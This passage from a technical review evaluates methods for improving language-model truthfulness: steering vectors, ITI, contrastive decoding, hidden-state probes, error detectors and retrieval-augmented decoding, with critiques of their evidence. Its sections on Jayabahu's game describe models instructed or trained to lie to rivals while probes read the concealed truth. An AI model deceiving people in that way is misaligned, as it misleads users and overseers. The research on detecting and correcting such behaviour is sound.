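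Ying and colleagues tested steering on Llama-8B with 1,024 factual questions not used to find the directions. For each question, they measured the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Domain-specific directions raised this by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are tiny. A rise of 0.05 would turn an even choice between the two answers into 51% against 49%. The domain-specific directions mostly reinforced correct answers that were already more likely than the wrong ones, and did very little when the wrong answer was more likely.

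The general direction may have done badly because its training data included sycophantic lies, which have little to do with factual questions. The direction learned only from sycophancy did even more harm. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that the direction that classifies accurately on the widest range of datasets is the best one for steering. Liu and colleagues left steering with their pooled direction to later work, so the most promising general direction has not been tested this way.

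A probe's poor transfer doesn't prove that steering will fail. ITI's TruthfulQA directions slightly raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on three other benchmarks, although a TruthfulQA probe on a related model scored close to chance on other datasets. The steering may have helped for reasons unrelated to truth, or the probe's threshold may partly explain its low accuracy.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of how steering vectors transfer. It tested two models that are now old, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, on 40 datasets, mostly about personality and opinions but including TruthfulQA. On several datasets, steering moved the model's answers the wrong way for almost half of the questions. Tan and colleagues then tested transfer between prompts, rather than between datasets, by adding instructions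 that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. Datasets that had been easy to steer mostly remained so, with a rank correlation between the original and changed settings of 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether steering vectors transfer between datasets, though for a different goal, making a model's written reasoning reflect what influenced its answer. On Gemma-3 12B, vectors worked about as well on other datasets as on the ones they came from, and the size of the effect depended mainly on the dataset they were applied to. On Qwen-3.5 9B, steering worked consistently only on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but vectors from any of the datasets worked there. A vector may therefore fail on a new dataset because no vector works on that dataset, rather than because it doesn't transfer.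 Telling these cases apart requires comparing it with a vector trained on the new dataset.

*TRACESTEER* (2026) reports that a steering method trained only on TruthfulQA improved two diffusion language models on five other benchmarks, including MMLU and the yes-or-no question set BoolQ. But the method uses a trained module that computes a new steering adjustment for each input as the model writes, so the result does not show that a fixed truth direction transfers.

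## What does reliance on internal states cost?

Even if a truth direction held on every dataset, users would need access to the model's internal state and would have to find the right layers, heads and intervention strength for each model. The state would also have to contain the truth about the question being asked, and changing it would have to change the answer.

### Who can run the methods?

The table compares what the methods need. The last column gives the labelled data that researchers used in the original tests.

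| Method | What the user must reach | What the user must choose | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought or self-critique | Text | Wording of the prompt | None |
| Context-aware or instructive decoding | Logits under two prompts | Strength | None to build the contrast |
| Contrastive decoding | Logits from two models | Small model, cut-off | None to build the contrast |
| Induce-then-contrast decoding | Logits from the model and a fine-tuned copy | Training data for the copy, strength | 10,000 false answers |
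| DoLa | Vectors from several layers, vocabulary head | Bucket of layers | About 400 questions |
| Pruned contrast | Control over which layers run | Layers to skip, strength | Validation questions from TruthfulQA |
| CAA | Write access to a layer | Layer, strength | 1,000 questions with a true and an invented answer |
| ITI | Write access to attention heads | Number of heads, strength | About 300 answers in the smallest test |

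Contrastive methods also require the user to pick every token from the adjusted scores, instead of leaving that to the company's software.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has all this access, and so does the company that trains a closed one. Outside customers have much less, and some of the newest models give them less than older ones did. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra doesn't return log-probabilities or let customers change the temperature. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the same limits apply to the other GPT-6 models whenever reasoning is on. Customers can turn it off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6.1 Sol or Astra. They can see token probabilities only with reasoning off, which could easily reduce accuracy by more than a decoding method would improve it.

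Anthropic has similar limits. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format but ignores the options for log-probabilities and logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the logits of chosen tokens. On Claude 4.7 and later models, a temperature below 1 produces an error. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives the same rule for that model on Amazon's cloud service, so customers there can't run greedy decoding.

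Google's policy is less clear. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced that Google's cloud customers could see log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. Users later complained on Google's forum that newer models had stopped returning them. The post *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* quotes an error message to that effect for two preview models. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them but 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. These reports come from individual users and don't cover Gemini 4.

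None of this documentation describes a way for customers to read layer outputs or change activations. An outside customer can therefore use prompting on all of these models, but can't run DoLa, the pruned contrast, CAA or ITI. GPT-6 Astra also doesn't support methods that need only logits. Where OpenAI does return log-probabilities, it gives at most 20 candidates per position, and a customer would have to request the answer one token at a time. Context-aware decoding of a 200-token answer would take 400 requests, because each token needs predictions under two prompts.

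### What does a new model require?

The layer that best separates true from false statements varies between models and datasets. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of six models to find it. On the HaluEval2 dataset, the best layer was usually 18 in Llama-2-7B and 28 in Llama-3.1-8B, although both models have 32 layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was usually layer 19 on two datasets but layer 4 on a third, HELM. The choice of layer for HELM was also unstable, since five overlapping samples of its training data led to five different layers.

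Finding a layer can be quick. Armstrong and colleagues needed only 50 labelled questions to compute a direction for picking the correct answer from a given set, and using 100 didn't improve it. Computing a direction took under five minutes on a consumer graphics card. In all five of their models, the best layer was between 56% and 70% of the way through, so a user could search that range first. But their largest model had 8 billion parameters, and they were scoring answers, not steering. Steering also requires generating and marking a new set of answers for each strength tested.

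A more serious risk is that the search appears to succeed but finds the wrong direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this can happen in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model is supposed to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes to read the bit from Llama-3.1-8B's internal state during conversations with allies, then tested them on conversations with rivals.

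Jayabahu repeated this with 14 versions of the instructions. New probes trained for each version had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while a single probe trained on a separate reference version stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one version, the new probe and the reference probe were both 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986.

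This can happen because, with allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so it is impossible to tell from the training data which of the two a probe has learned to read. With rivals they are opposites, so a probe that reads the planned answer ranks the truth backwards. But keeping an old probe isn't always safer. In a harder version of the game, where Gemma-2-9B had to work out the bit from other information, an old probe fell to 0.282 while new ones reached 1.000. Someone recalibrating a method for a new model therefore needs labelled examples in which the truth differs from the signals that usually match it, as well as a good validation score.

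### Do internal states contain the truth?

Part of the evidence that internal states carry information about truth comes from a 2023 study by Azaria and Mitchell, who trained a small neural network to separate true from false statements using a model's internal state. On Llama-2-7B, the network was right about 83% of the time on topics left out of its training. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced this result but objected that many of the false statements were absurd, such as one about zebras that move by flying. A language model would seldom write such a sentence.

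They therefore built two harder tests. The first kept the same kinds of sentence but used false statements that were about as predictable to the model as the true ones. The best average accuracy on Llama-2-7B fell to 77%.

The second test used answers the model wrote itself. Servedio and colleagues asked it TriviaQA questions ten times each, kept those it got right about half the time, and used GPT-4o mini to mark the answers. They trained new probes on these answers and tested them on questions from quiz websites left out of the training. Average accuracy was at most 59% on Llama-2-7B and 58% on OPT-6.7B, compared with about 50% for guessing. Tuning the threshold didn't help.

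The second test is especially relevant to decoding methods because it uses questions that the model can answer correctly but often doesn't, so a better choice of words could help. The test is also unusually hard, because each question has about as many right answers as wrong ones, so a probe gains nothing by recognising difficult questions. The result covers only two old models, and Servedio and colleagues acknowledge that more human checking of the data would help.

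Probes are often more accurate than a model's own answers, which might suggest that the model has the right answer internally but gives a different one. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined this idea in *Cognitive Dissonance*, using two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who pooled 41 datasets.) Each cell shows two accuracies in per cent, first for the model's own answers and then for the probe.

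| Dataset | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8 → 62.9 | 61.8 → 62.5 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 76.1 → 78.8 | 84.1 → 88.6 |
| CREAK (true or false claims) | 51.1 → 63.5 | 50.4 → 71.0 |

They sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe were:

- In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- In heterogeneity, the model and the probe do well on different questions.
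- In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu, Casper and colleagues use the word in line with earlier work and don't mean that the model intends to deceive.

Only "deception" clearly fits the idea that a model can represent the right answer internally but not output it. It was rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. It was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors and the models' own answers were barely better than guessing. Liu, Casper and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and think a better one could substantially change the pattern, especially on CREAK.

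The probe also had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples and the model did not. When Liu, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on true answers, the model's answers beat the probe's by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 points on BoolQ.

Some apparently hidden knowledge is already visible in the logits. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. The logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" did nearly as well, at 0.89. This difference was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it was always positive, so greedy decoding always produced "yes".

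Subtracting a constant from this difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt instead raised it to 82%, without access to logits or internal states. On the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe's lead over the logits shrank to less than 0.01 (0.989 against 0.980). Armstrong and colleagues may have become more doubtful about hidden knowledge too, since their paper *Correctness Is a Direction* is also listed as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

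Yes-or-no questions may be a special case. Villuri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gekhman and colleagues that found a much larger gap on factual questions, where internal states were 40% better than token probabilities at scoring candidate answers. But they also found that ten surface features of a written answer could match or beat probes on new data, so such a gap doesn't prove that the model has hidden knowledge.

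If a model never learned a fact, a probe or decoding method can't recover it. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, gave eight models questions with several candidate answers and read from their internal states which candidate each model recognised. This picked out the right answer 70% to 87% of the time when the model knew it, but only 28% to 40% when it didn't (guessing would give 25%). After unlearning, which removes a fact from a model, recognition fell to the level for facts the model had never known.

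The same limit follows from how the methods work. A model that never learned who founded a company has no information that would favour the founder's name at any layer, so DoLa could promote the right name only by luck. On several newer models, the early-layer prediction is also too flat to add anything. The fixed vector in ITI or CAA can't contain the answer to every question. It can make the model more cautious, which may prevent a false answer but doesn't supply a true one. Context-aware decoding can supply a new fact only if the prompt includes a document containing it.

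### Does a readable signal steer?

Jayabahu's game also shows that a direction can reveal the truth perfectly and still have little influence on the answer. In one experiment, Gemma-2-9B was instructed to lie to rivals and did so about 80% of the time. At the final layer, a direction learned only from conversations with allies ranked the bits almost perfectly backwards in conversations with rivals (AUROC 0.015). A direction learned from conversations with both allies and rivals ranked them perfectly.

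Jayabahu then added each direction to the internal state at layer 32, at various strengths, and measured how often the model told rivals the truth when the bit was 1. This share ranged from 16% to 93% with the ally direction, but only from 37% to 52% with the combined direction. When the bit was 0, the combined direction never produced a truthful answer. Although the combined direction was better for reading the truth, it was less effective at changing the answer, at least at this layer. This is possibly because the ally direction partly reflects the answer the model is about to give, so it acts on the output more directly.

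Steering was even harder in models trained with reinforcement learning to lie to rivals. On Gemma-2-9B, the combined direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. On Qwen2.5-14B, it made the model truthful in up to 57% of cases where the bit was 1, but this took a steering vector more than twice as long as the typical internal state vector.

The experiment differs from ordinary use of ITI. The model had been instructed or trained to lie, rather than making a mistake, and the prompt contained the right answer. The probes also detected whether the bit was 0 or 1, whereas ITI's directions separate true answers from false ones. Adding a direction therefore pushed every conversation towards the same bit, and Jayabahu notes that the experiment can't show whether the model used the truth differently or came to favour one answer in general. But the result agrees with the maths experiments in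 *COMPASS*, where steering the heads that best revealed correct answers made the models less accurate.

### Detecting errors instead of correcting them

Internal states can still help predict errors, even if steering with them works badly. Guo and colleagues designed HalluTracer to predict errors from the internal state at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. In each layer, it picks the attention head whose probe works best on the training data. It then averages the selected probes' scores across layers, before converting them to probabilities.

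Averaging helps because different layers make partly different errors. Suppose that every layer's score is 1 higher on average for false statements than for true ones, and also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of ρ, the average over m layers has an error with a standard deviation of

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

Averaging the scores from 32 layers, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.72 times that of a single layer. If the errors follow a bell curve, AUROC rises from 0.76 for a single layer to 0.84 for the average. The user also doesn't have to find the best layer, and one uninformative layer has little effect because it contributes only one score in 32.

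Averaging across layers beat using the single layer that did best on the training data in all 18 combinations of model and dataset tested, by 0.6 to 5.2 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100). Learning a separate weight for each layer made almost no difference with the full training data, but when Guo and colleagues learned the weights from a sixteenth of the data, they did up to 9.2 points worse than a plain average. HalluTracer therefore makes the choice of layer much less important, but it still needs labelled examples for each model and access to its attention heads.

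Guo and colleagues compared HalluTracer with five other detectors on four benchmarks, using six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. HalluTracer had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. It scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements, but only between 0.71 and 0.81 when predicting whether the model's own answers to TruthfulQA would contain an error. These scores, like Servedio and colleagues' results, suggest that simple true-or-false statements make the problem look easier than it is.

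*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) also found that, before the model had written anything, a probe could separate questions the model knew from questions it got wrong in all eight attempts. The AUROC was 0.953 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 on Gemma-4-31B, compared with at most 0.58 using question length alone. The decline with size raises some doubt about how well such probes would work on the largest models. In Guo and colleagues' TruthfulQA results, however, scores for Qwen2.5 models rose with size, from 0.75 at 7 billion parameters to 0.81 at 32 billion.

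Predicting an error is easier than correcting one because a detector can succeed just by recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong. HalluTracer scores a TruthfulQA question before the answer exists, so the score is the same whether the answer that follows is right or wrong. A correction method has to favour the right answer over wrong answers to the same question, and Servedio and colleagues' probes could barely distinguish them.

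A detector's mistakes are also less harmful than those of a method that changes the model's internal states. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary check, while a badly chosen change can turn a right answer into a wrong one. When a detector finds a likely error, the system can look the answer up, which works even if the model never learned it.

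## Do newer methods avoid the three failures?

Two newer methods try to correct what the model writes, rather than work around its errors by looking the answer up. Retrieval-augmented decoding (RAD) adds predictions from a small store of correct answers without intervening in the model's layers. Steering with backtracking combines ITI with a detector, so that the model rewrites part of an answer when probes predict an error. Nguyen and colleagues introduced RAD in the paper where they made the three criticisms, so it is fair to judge RAD by them too.

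### How RAD works

Contrastive methods subtract a worse prediction from the model's own. RAD instead adds predictions that the same model made at similar points in correct answers. The user first builds the store:

1. Collect questions with correct answers. The main tests used 100 for each benchmark.
2. Run the model over each answer and save its logits for the next token at every position.
3. Save an embedding of the eight tokens before each position. An embedding is a vector that represents a text's meaning, and a small separate model computes it.

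When the model answers a new question, RAD does the following for every token:

1. Embed the last eight tokens and compute their cosine similarity to every stored embedding.
2. Keep the stored contexts with a similarity above 0.7 and average their logits, with more weight on the more similar ones.
3. Add half of this average to the model's current logits and choose the token with the highest total.

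The final score of token x is

z(x) + α Σ_i w_i z_i(x), with w_i = s_i / Σ_j s_j,

where z(x) is the model's current logit, z_i(x) is the logit stored with context i, and s_i is that context's similarity. The sums run over the contexts that passed the threshold, and the intervention strength α is 0.5. If no context passes, RAD chooses the same token as greedy decoding.

In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, after writing "The", the model gave similar logits to several next tokens, including the first pieces of "Yeti" and "coelacanth". Greedy decoding produced the wrong answer, "The Yeti", but using the retrieved logits changed it to the correct one, "The coelacanth".

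A second example shows the kind of evidence RAD uses. Asked when MS-DRGs, a US system for classifying hospital stays, went into effect, Qwen2.5-7B wrote "October 1, 2023" under greedy decoding. Its logits after "on October 1, 20" were 33.4 for "2" and 32.4 for "0". The retrieved context was " August 23, 20", with a similarity of 0.76 and stored logits of 19.5 for "2" and 44.8 for "0". Adding half of each stored logit to the model's own gives about 43 for "2" and 55 for "0", so RAD chose "0" and the model then wrote "2008".

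The stored date, which is unrelated to hospitals, only made a year in the 2000s more likely than one in the 2020s. It would have done the same for an event that happened in 2023. The judge marked the new answer as true, although Medicare introduced the system on October 1, 2007.

The stored logits are also the model's own predictions, not the actual next words of the correct answer. If the model would have continued a correct answer wrongly, the store contains that wrong prediction. An older method, kNN-LM, stores the actual next token, usually from millions of contexts. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) found that mixing in such neighbours lowers perplexity but can make the generated text worse.

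RAD mostly changes tokens at positions where the model's confidence is low. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B, it changed almost no tokens in the half of positions with the highest confidence, and 37% in the quarter with the lowest. Like the contrastive methods, it therefore does little to correct falsehoods that the model generates with high confidence.

### What RAD gains

Nguyen and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models, using a Cohere model as the judge. The table shows T\*I, here the product of the truthful and informative percentages. CAD is context-aware decoding. In the last column, the stored examples came from WikiQA for the TruthfulQA test and from TruthfulQA for the WikiQA test.

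| Model | Test | Greedy | DoLa | CAD | RAD | RAD, other dataset's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | TruthfulQA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 36.9 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 52.3 | 53.3 | 50.5 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| Mistral-7B | TruthfulQA | 55.7 | 55.9 | 54.5 | 57.9 | 57.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | TruthfulQA | 58.3 | 59.1 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | WikiQA | 50.4 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 51.5 | 48.4 |
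| Qwen2.5-7B | WikiQA | 68.7 | 68.8 | 65.3 | 69.9 | 69.4 |
| Mistral-7B | WikiQA | 71.8 | 72.0 | 68.6 | 72.9 | 73.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | WikiQA | 79.2 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 81.0 | 80.1 |

RAD has the highest score in every row when the examples come from the same dataset. DoLa stays within a point of greedy decoding, and context-aware decoding is usually below it. On a third benchmark, a set of general instructions called Alpaca, RAD beat greedy decoding on all four models but had the top score on only one. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 64.9%, while context-aware decoding scored 67.0%.

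Some of the baselines were weak. Context-aware decoding needs a document, and these questions have none. Judging by the prompts in the paper's appendix, it instead contrasted a prompt that included the instruction to answer in one or two sentences with one that didn't. kNN-LM used the 1,024 nearest neighbours from a store of only 2,316 contexts for WikiQA and 3,755 for TruthfulQA, so many of the neighbours must have been irrelevant. Nguyen and colleagues did not include ITI or chain-of-thought prompting.

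The TruthfulQA tests used 417 questions, a small sample for gains of this size. In Sun's tests on the full benchmark, a lower temperature changed the verdict on 14% of questions and the learned adapter changed it on 20%. If RAD changes a similar share, the standard error for 417 questions is 1.8 to 2.2 points, and the 95% margin is about ±4 points. This estimate is rough because Sun counted answers that were both truthful and informative, whereas T\*I here multiplies the two separate rates.

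By this estimate, only the 5.0-point gain on Gemma-2-9B is larger than chance would easily produce. The other three gains are 2.2 or 2.3 points, or 7 to 10 more truthful answers each. All four models improved, by an average of 2.9 points, which is stronger evidence of a small real benefit than any single gain. The gains aren't independent, though, because every model answered the same questions with the same stored examples.

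Several details suggest the true effect is smaller still. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the Qwen2.5-7B answers, RAD still ranked first on TruthfulQA, but its gain fell from 2.3 points to 1.2. The settings also seem to have been tuned on the test questions, since the experiments that varied the context length, the threshold and α all peaked at 54.6%, the same score as the main result. With α at 1 instead of 0.5, the score was 50.2%, below greedy decoding.

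Overlap between the stored and test texts may matter too. Some eight-token contexts had a similarity of exactly 1 with a stored context, which could happen with a stock phrase or a repeated fact. When Nguyen and colleagues removed these matches, RAD's TruthfulQA score on Qwen2.5-7B fell to 53.2%, only 0.9 points above greedy decoding. The gain on Alpaca almost disappeared, while the gain on WikiQA did not change. These differences are also within the margin of error, but they give some reason to doubt that similarity of meaning explains most of RAD's improvement.

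On HaluEval's dialogue task, RAD reduced the share of responses with invented content from 33.7% to 27.9% on Qwen2.5-3B, but by at most one percentage point on the other three models. In summarisation, it slightly increased Mistral-7B's share, from 18.3% to 19.2%.

### Does RAD escape its own charges?

Nguyen and colleagues describe RAD as more stable than worked examples in the prompt, but they used one fixed prompt template for each task and didn't reword any questions to test this. RAD retrieves contexts using the last eight tokens, which gives some protection because those tokens all come from the answer once the model has written eight. But the first few tokens often determine what an answer says, and at that point most of the eight tokens probably come from the end of the prompt. In the coelacanth example, only "The" came from the answer. A different ending to the prompt could therefore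 change which contexts RAD retrieves.

RAD may also depend on which examples the user stores, just as prompting can depend on which worked examples are included. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of examples but always took them from the start of the training set, so the effect of a different selection is unknown. They emphasise in their abstract that ten examples are enough to build a store. With ten, RAD raised TruthfulQA scores by 1.3 points on both Qwen models, 0.2 on Mistral-7B and 2.4 on Gemma-2-9B. An ordinary baseline did better than RAD with ten examples on every model except Qwen2.5-3B.

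The evidence on generalisation is better. With examples from the other dataset, RAD beat DoLa in six of eight cases and greedy decoding in seven. It lost to greedy decoding only with Qwen2.5-3B on WikiQA, where it scored 48.4% against 50.4%. The switch reduced RAD's average gain over greedy decoding from 2.9 to 1.7 points on TruthfulQA and from 1.3 to 0.3 on WikiQA. The WikiQA test has 633 questions and a margin of error of about ±3 points, so the loss and most of the gains could be due to chance.

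TruthfulQA's answers about misconceptions seldom contain the facts needed to answer WikiQA's questions, yet on Mistral-7B they helped more than WikiQA's own examples did. If that gain is real, RAD probably transfers something about the form of a good answer, as it did with the date. Both datasets consist of short factual questions, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test long answers or stored examples from a very different field.

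RAD doesn't read or change a model's layers, so nobody has to search for the right layer or head. It still needs the logits of every token in the vocabulary, when building the store and at every generation step, and the main closed models don't provide them. Each model also needs its own store, because the stored logits are specific to that model and its vocabulary. For Qwen2.5-7B, a store of 100 examples took up 3 to 24 gigabytes. Building it usually took less than half an hour, and retrieval added about five milliseconds per token.

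### A smaller store: GRAD

Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2025) argue in *GRAD* that RAD, which they call by its earlier name CAAD, matches contexts only coarsely because embeddings lose the order of tokens. Graph-retrieved adaptive decoding (GRAD) simplifies the store to a table of which token follows which. To build the table, GRAD runs the model over 100 questions with answers, and each time token v follows token u, it adds the model's logit for v to the entry for that pair. While the model generates text, GRAD looks up the last token, rescales the entries for every token that followed it, multiplies them by a strength α and adds them to the current logits.

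GRAD's table is small, with 2,073 pairs for WikiQA, but it uses only one token of context. In the paper's main example, greedy decoding wrongly said that the last La Niña event began in October 2020. GRAD's table favoured a blank space after "from", and the model then wrote "July 2020", the correct month. As with RAD's date, the correction did not come from evidence about the question.

GRAD raised T\*I on WikiQA by 1.0 to 2.2 points on three instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Its best result was on PreciseWikiQA, a set of short factual questions, where Llama-3.2-3B's share of correct answers rose from 20.5% to 27.4%, too large a gain to be chance with 1,000 questions. Qwen2.5-3B gained only one point. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper reports a rise from 25.5% to 26.2%, but this doesn't fit its other figures. With GRAD, the model refused 25.7% of the questions, and 67.8%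 of its remaining answers were wrong or unverifiable, which leaves 23.9% correct, fewer than with greedy decoding.

GRAD also gained 6 to 10 points on questions whose passage doesn't contain the answer. The correct response to every such question is to say that the answer is missing. GRAD built its table from 100 questions of the same type, so it may have learned to favour that response. The test included no answerable questions, so it couldn't show whether GRAD also says the answer is missing when the passage contains it.

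A strength that works on one task can greatly lower the score on another. Nguyen and colleagues set the strength, α, to 1 on most benchmarks but to 0.1 on WikiQA. On Qwen2.5-3B, the WikiQA score was 57.4% without GRAD, 59.6% with an α of 0.1, 41.9% with 1 and 11.9% with 2. The rescaling may contribute. It is meant to bring the table's entries into the same range as the model's logits, but the printed formula has the ratio upside down. If the largest entry is 100 and the largest logit is 25, the formula turns the entry into 400 instead of 25. This could be a misprint that doesn't affect the code.

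GRAD doesn't need access to the model's layers, but it clearly has trouble generalising. Neither GRAD nor RAD has been tested on reworded prompts, and the paper doesn't compare the two methods.

### Steering with backtracking

*Steering When Necessary* addresses a different weakness, which is that ITI pushes every answer equally hard, including those that were already right. The method first trains a probe on each attention head, as ITI does, and selects the 24 most accurate. It then works as follows:

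1. The model writes normally. From the tenth token on, the selected probes estimate after each token how likely it is that the answer is going wrong, and the method averages their estimates into one probability, p.
2. If p exceeds a threshold, usually 0.4 or 0.5, the method deletes the last ten tokens.
3. The model rewrites them and finishes the answer with steering at a strength of p × α.

With an α of 60, for example, a p of 0.5 gives a strength of 30 and a p of 0.9 gives 54. The method goes back to earlier tokens because the ones that caused the error usually come before the probes detect it. One version steers with the probes' directions and another with the difference between means. The table shows the percentage scores on TruthfulQA for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

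| Method | Truthful | Informative | Combined (product) | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 66.8 | 99.5 | 66.5 | 33.4 |
| ITI | 94.5 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 38.3 |
| Backtracking, probe directions | 93.9 | 85.8 | 80.6 | 48.7 |
| Backtracking, difference between means | 88.4 | 95.0 | 83.9 | 46.1 |

Backtracking keeps more written answers informative than ITI does, as one would expect if it leaves good answers alone. But it doesn't make written answers more truthful than ITI does.

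However, the method may have steered nearly every answer. With a threshold of 0.4, it flagged 407 answers. Several related scores correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 409 but not out of the full 817, which suggests that the experiment covered only half of TruthfulQA. Setting the threshold to 0, which flags every answer at the first check, gave a combined score of 78.2%, only 2.4 points lower. Varying the strength with p didn't help written answers either, since a fixed strength for flagged answers scored 82.1%.

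The unsteered score is also hard to interpret. The written scores were identical at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, which suggests that the method no longer steered anything. The combined score should then have returned to the unsteered score of about 66.5%, but it was 54.9%, because only 84.4% of answers were informative. The researchers therefore probably generated or judged the two sets of unsteered answers under different conditions. This affects the main argument for backtracking. Steering from the moment of detection, without deleting anything, scored 62.1%, which appears harmful if the unsteered score is 66.5% but helpful if it is 54.9%.

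The multiple-choice gains are larger but are weak evidence about what the model writes. At an extreme α of 500, only 6% of written answers were informative, yet MC2 reached 75.5%, the highest value in the experiment, compared with 51.1% without steering. MC2 probably rose because the probes take each ready-made answer as input and set the steering strength used to score it. If so, the score partly measures how well the probes classify answers. This could also explain why accuracy on StoryCloze rose from 60% to 94% even though ITI had no effect there.

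The three charges apply to this method about as much as to ITI:

- The paper contains no rewording test. Probes tend to work less well on unfamiliar text, and here the same probes decide both when to steer and, in one version, in which direction. If a conversation reversed what a probe's direction means, the method could flag a true answer and then push it towards a false one.
- Probes and directions from TruthfulQA raised MC2 on Natural Questions from 49.5% to 59.3% and on TriviaQA from 61.2% to 67.6%. ITI alone reached 56.5% and 66.5%, so most of this transfer isn't due to backtracking. The method also raised multiple-choice scores on all six models in the main comparison and on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but each model needs its own probes.
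- The user needs to read and change attention heads while the model writes, and has to choose the strength carefully. The combined score was 80.6% with an α of 60, 71.2% with 70 and 18.1% with 100.

There seem to be no independent tests of RAD, GRAD or steering with backtracking. Sun's study of 15 methods includes none of them, and we can't rank them against one another from the published results. The RAD and GRAD papers used the same judge but shared only one benchmark, WikiQA, with 633 test questions for RAD and 1,000 for GRAD. Even with greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-3B's WikiQA scores differ, at 50.4% in the RAD paper and 57.4% in the GRAD paper. The backtracking paper used other judges and tested written answers mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which neither of the other papers included.
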